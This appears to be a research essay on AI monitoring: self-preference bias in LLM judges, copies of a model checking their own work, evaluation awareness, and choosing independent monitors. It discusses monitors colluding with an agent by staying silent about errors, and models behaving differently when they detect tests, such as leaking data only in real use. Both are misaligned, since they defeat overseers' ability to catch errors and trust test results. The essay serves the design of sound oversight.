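*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from uncertainty by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that answer too, which suggests that they couldn't identify the right one. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

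Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. Each model then scored all the selections out of seven. Two judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, too little variation for a useful comparison. The other eight preferred their own selections by only 0.003 points after adjusting for quality. But labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whichever model had made it.

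The layout of the conversation can affect a monitor's ratings more than labels saying who wrote the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code patches. In a fresh context, a working patch scored higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. When a model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, the figure fell to 89%. It stayed at 99% for patches from another model, so a developer who tested the monitor on prepared examples would have missed the problem. Telling the model who wrote the patch usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

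This bias mostly affects a copy that checks its own work, and developers can largely avoid it by having a new copy check the work instead. Consistency training should also reduce it. A developer could record the model's ratings of its work in a fresh context and train it to give the same ratings in the original conversation.

Work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), cited by Khullar and colleagues, gives one reason to expect the opposite. It traced self-preference to models favouring text that is predictable to them. If consistency training narrows the range of a model's output, the agent's work will become more predictable to its monitor, and the monitor may favour it more. This effect is probably smaller than that of shared mistakes, because much of the measured self-preference disappears under better controls.

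### Staying silent on purpose

For two copies to coordinate against the overseer, the monitor must notice the agent's error and have a goal that reporting it would harm, and the agent must act expecting the monitor to stay silent. Consistency makes that expectation more reliable, but it doesn't give the model such a goal. If the model already has one, training it to behave the same way in every role would make that goal more likely to persist under the monitor's different instructions. The same training helps the overseer if the model's goal is to report honestly.

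Copies have had limited success coordinating in one-shot games, and pricing agents had hundreds of rounds to learn from each other. This is only mildly reassuring, because for a monitor, staying silent is a much simpler choice than most of those in the games. As of March 2026, Khullar and colleagues described deliberate collusion by monitors as a hypothesis from earlier work. They considered their own models very unlikely to be scheming, but still found failures with consequences similar to those of collusion.

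The overseer therefore can't tell from a 60% miss rate why the monitor missed the errors. To narrow down the cause, the overseer can show the monitor the same errors as anonymous exercises with nothing at stake. If the monitor still misses them, the most likely explanation is a blind spot. If it finds them, it had the ability all along, and the cause could be favouritism or deliberate silence.

### What overseers gain from consistency

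Developers can test a model in only some contexts and need the results to hold in others, but at present they often can't rely on this. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that one ordinary sentence about being tested changed the judgments of many deployed models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because it so often mentioned being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by a British government institute, warns that such behaviour could stop test results from predicting how models behave in real use.

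The difference also appears outside artificial cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found considerably more signs of test awareness when GPT-5.2 took traditional tests than when it handled real traffic. Simulated deployments came much closer to real traffic, so making tests more realistic is another way to narrow the difference.

Behaviour that depends on a hidden condition is especially hard to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions a harmless case in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data that code expects) during tests but not in real use. Suppose instead that a model leaks private data in 5% of real conversations but never in tests. No number of tests will reveal the leaks. If it also leaked in 5% of tests, 60 tests would have a 95% chance of catching at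 least one leak.

Consistency training could make such conditions matter less by teaching the model to give the same answer whether or not it is told that the conversation is a test. When Gautam and colleagues trained away misbehaviour that depended on an instruction, the effect extended to paraphrases of the instruction and indirect hints. But a developer still has to think of roughly the right condition, and the model needs to behave well in the context where the training answers are generated.

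The drawback is that rerunning a more predictable monitor catches fewer additional errors. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of missing each error on every run, three runs will all miss a given error only 0.8% of the time, though acting on a flag from any run also produces more false alarms. Extra runs add nothing if the monitor misses the same 20% of errors every time.

Repeated runs are also less likely to expose an error when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few exam questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong answer and repeated it in most runs.

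Predictability and independence conflict mainly when a developer expects one model to provide both. It seems better to train the agent for consistency, so that tests of it are more informative, and to get independence from a source other than that model.

### Using a different model as the monitor

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from a monitor as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose 90% of all answers are right and the monitor never rejects a correct one. If it misses 20% of the wrong answers, the gain is 7.8 percentage points, and if it misses 60%, the gain is 3.8.

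Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that models gained more when a model from another family checked their answers than when they checked their own. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Shared blind spots may be only part of the reason, because these models often check their work before answering, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their answers.

Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. These results don't necessarily conflict with Lu's, because Gorbett's same-family pairs were different models rather than exact copies. Most of the benefit may come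 from replacing an exact copy with a different model, even one from the same family.

The monitor's accuracy can easily matter more than which model family it comes from. In the example, errors get through in 6.3% of tasks when the correlation is 0.36 and in 5.1% when it is 0.26. That advantage disappears if the less correlated monitor gets 28% of tasks wrong instead of 20%. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of stronger models. A developer whose own model is the best available may therefore have to choose between a capable monitor and an independent one.

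Adding several monitors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven families had a φ of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Every additional model also needs its own testing, and using another company's model may mean sending it confidential work.

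These results support using a different model as the monitor when a comparably accurate one is available. Developers should compare candidate monitors by how often they miss the agent's errors, since a monitor that catches other models' errors may still miss the agent's.

A developer with only one good model can instead change how the monitor checks. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, look for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decide between them. The model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than it did with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. For code, a monitor can write a test and run it. A copy may still choose the wrong test, but its beliefs about the code can't change the test's result.
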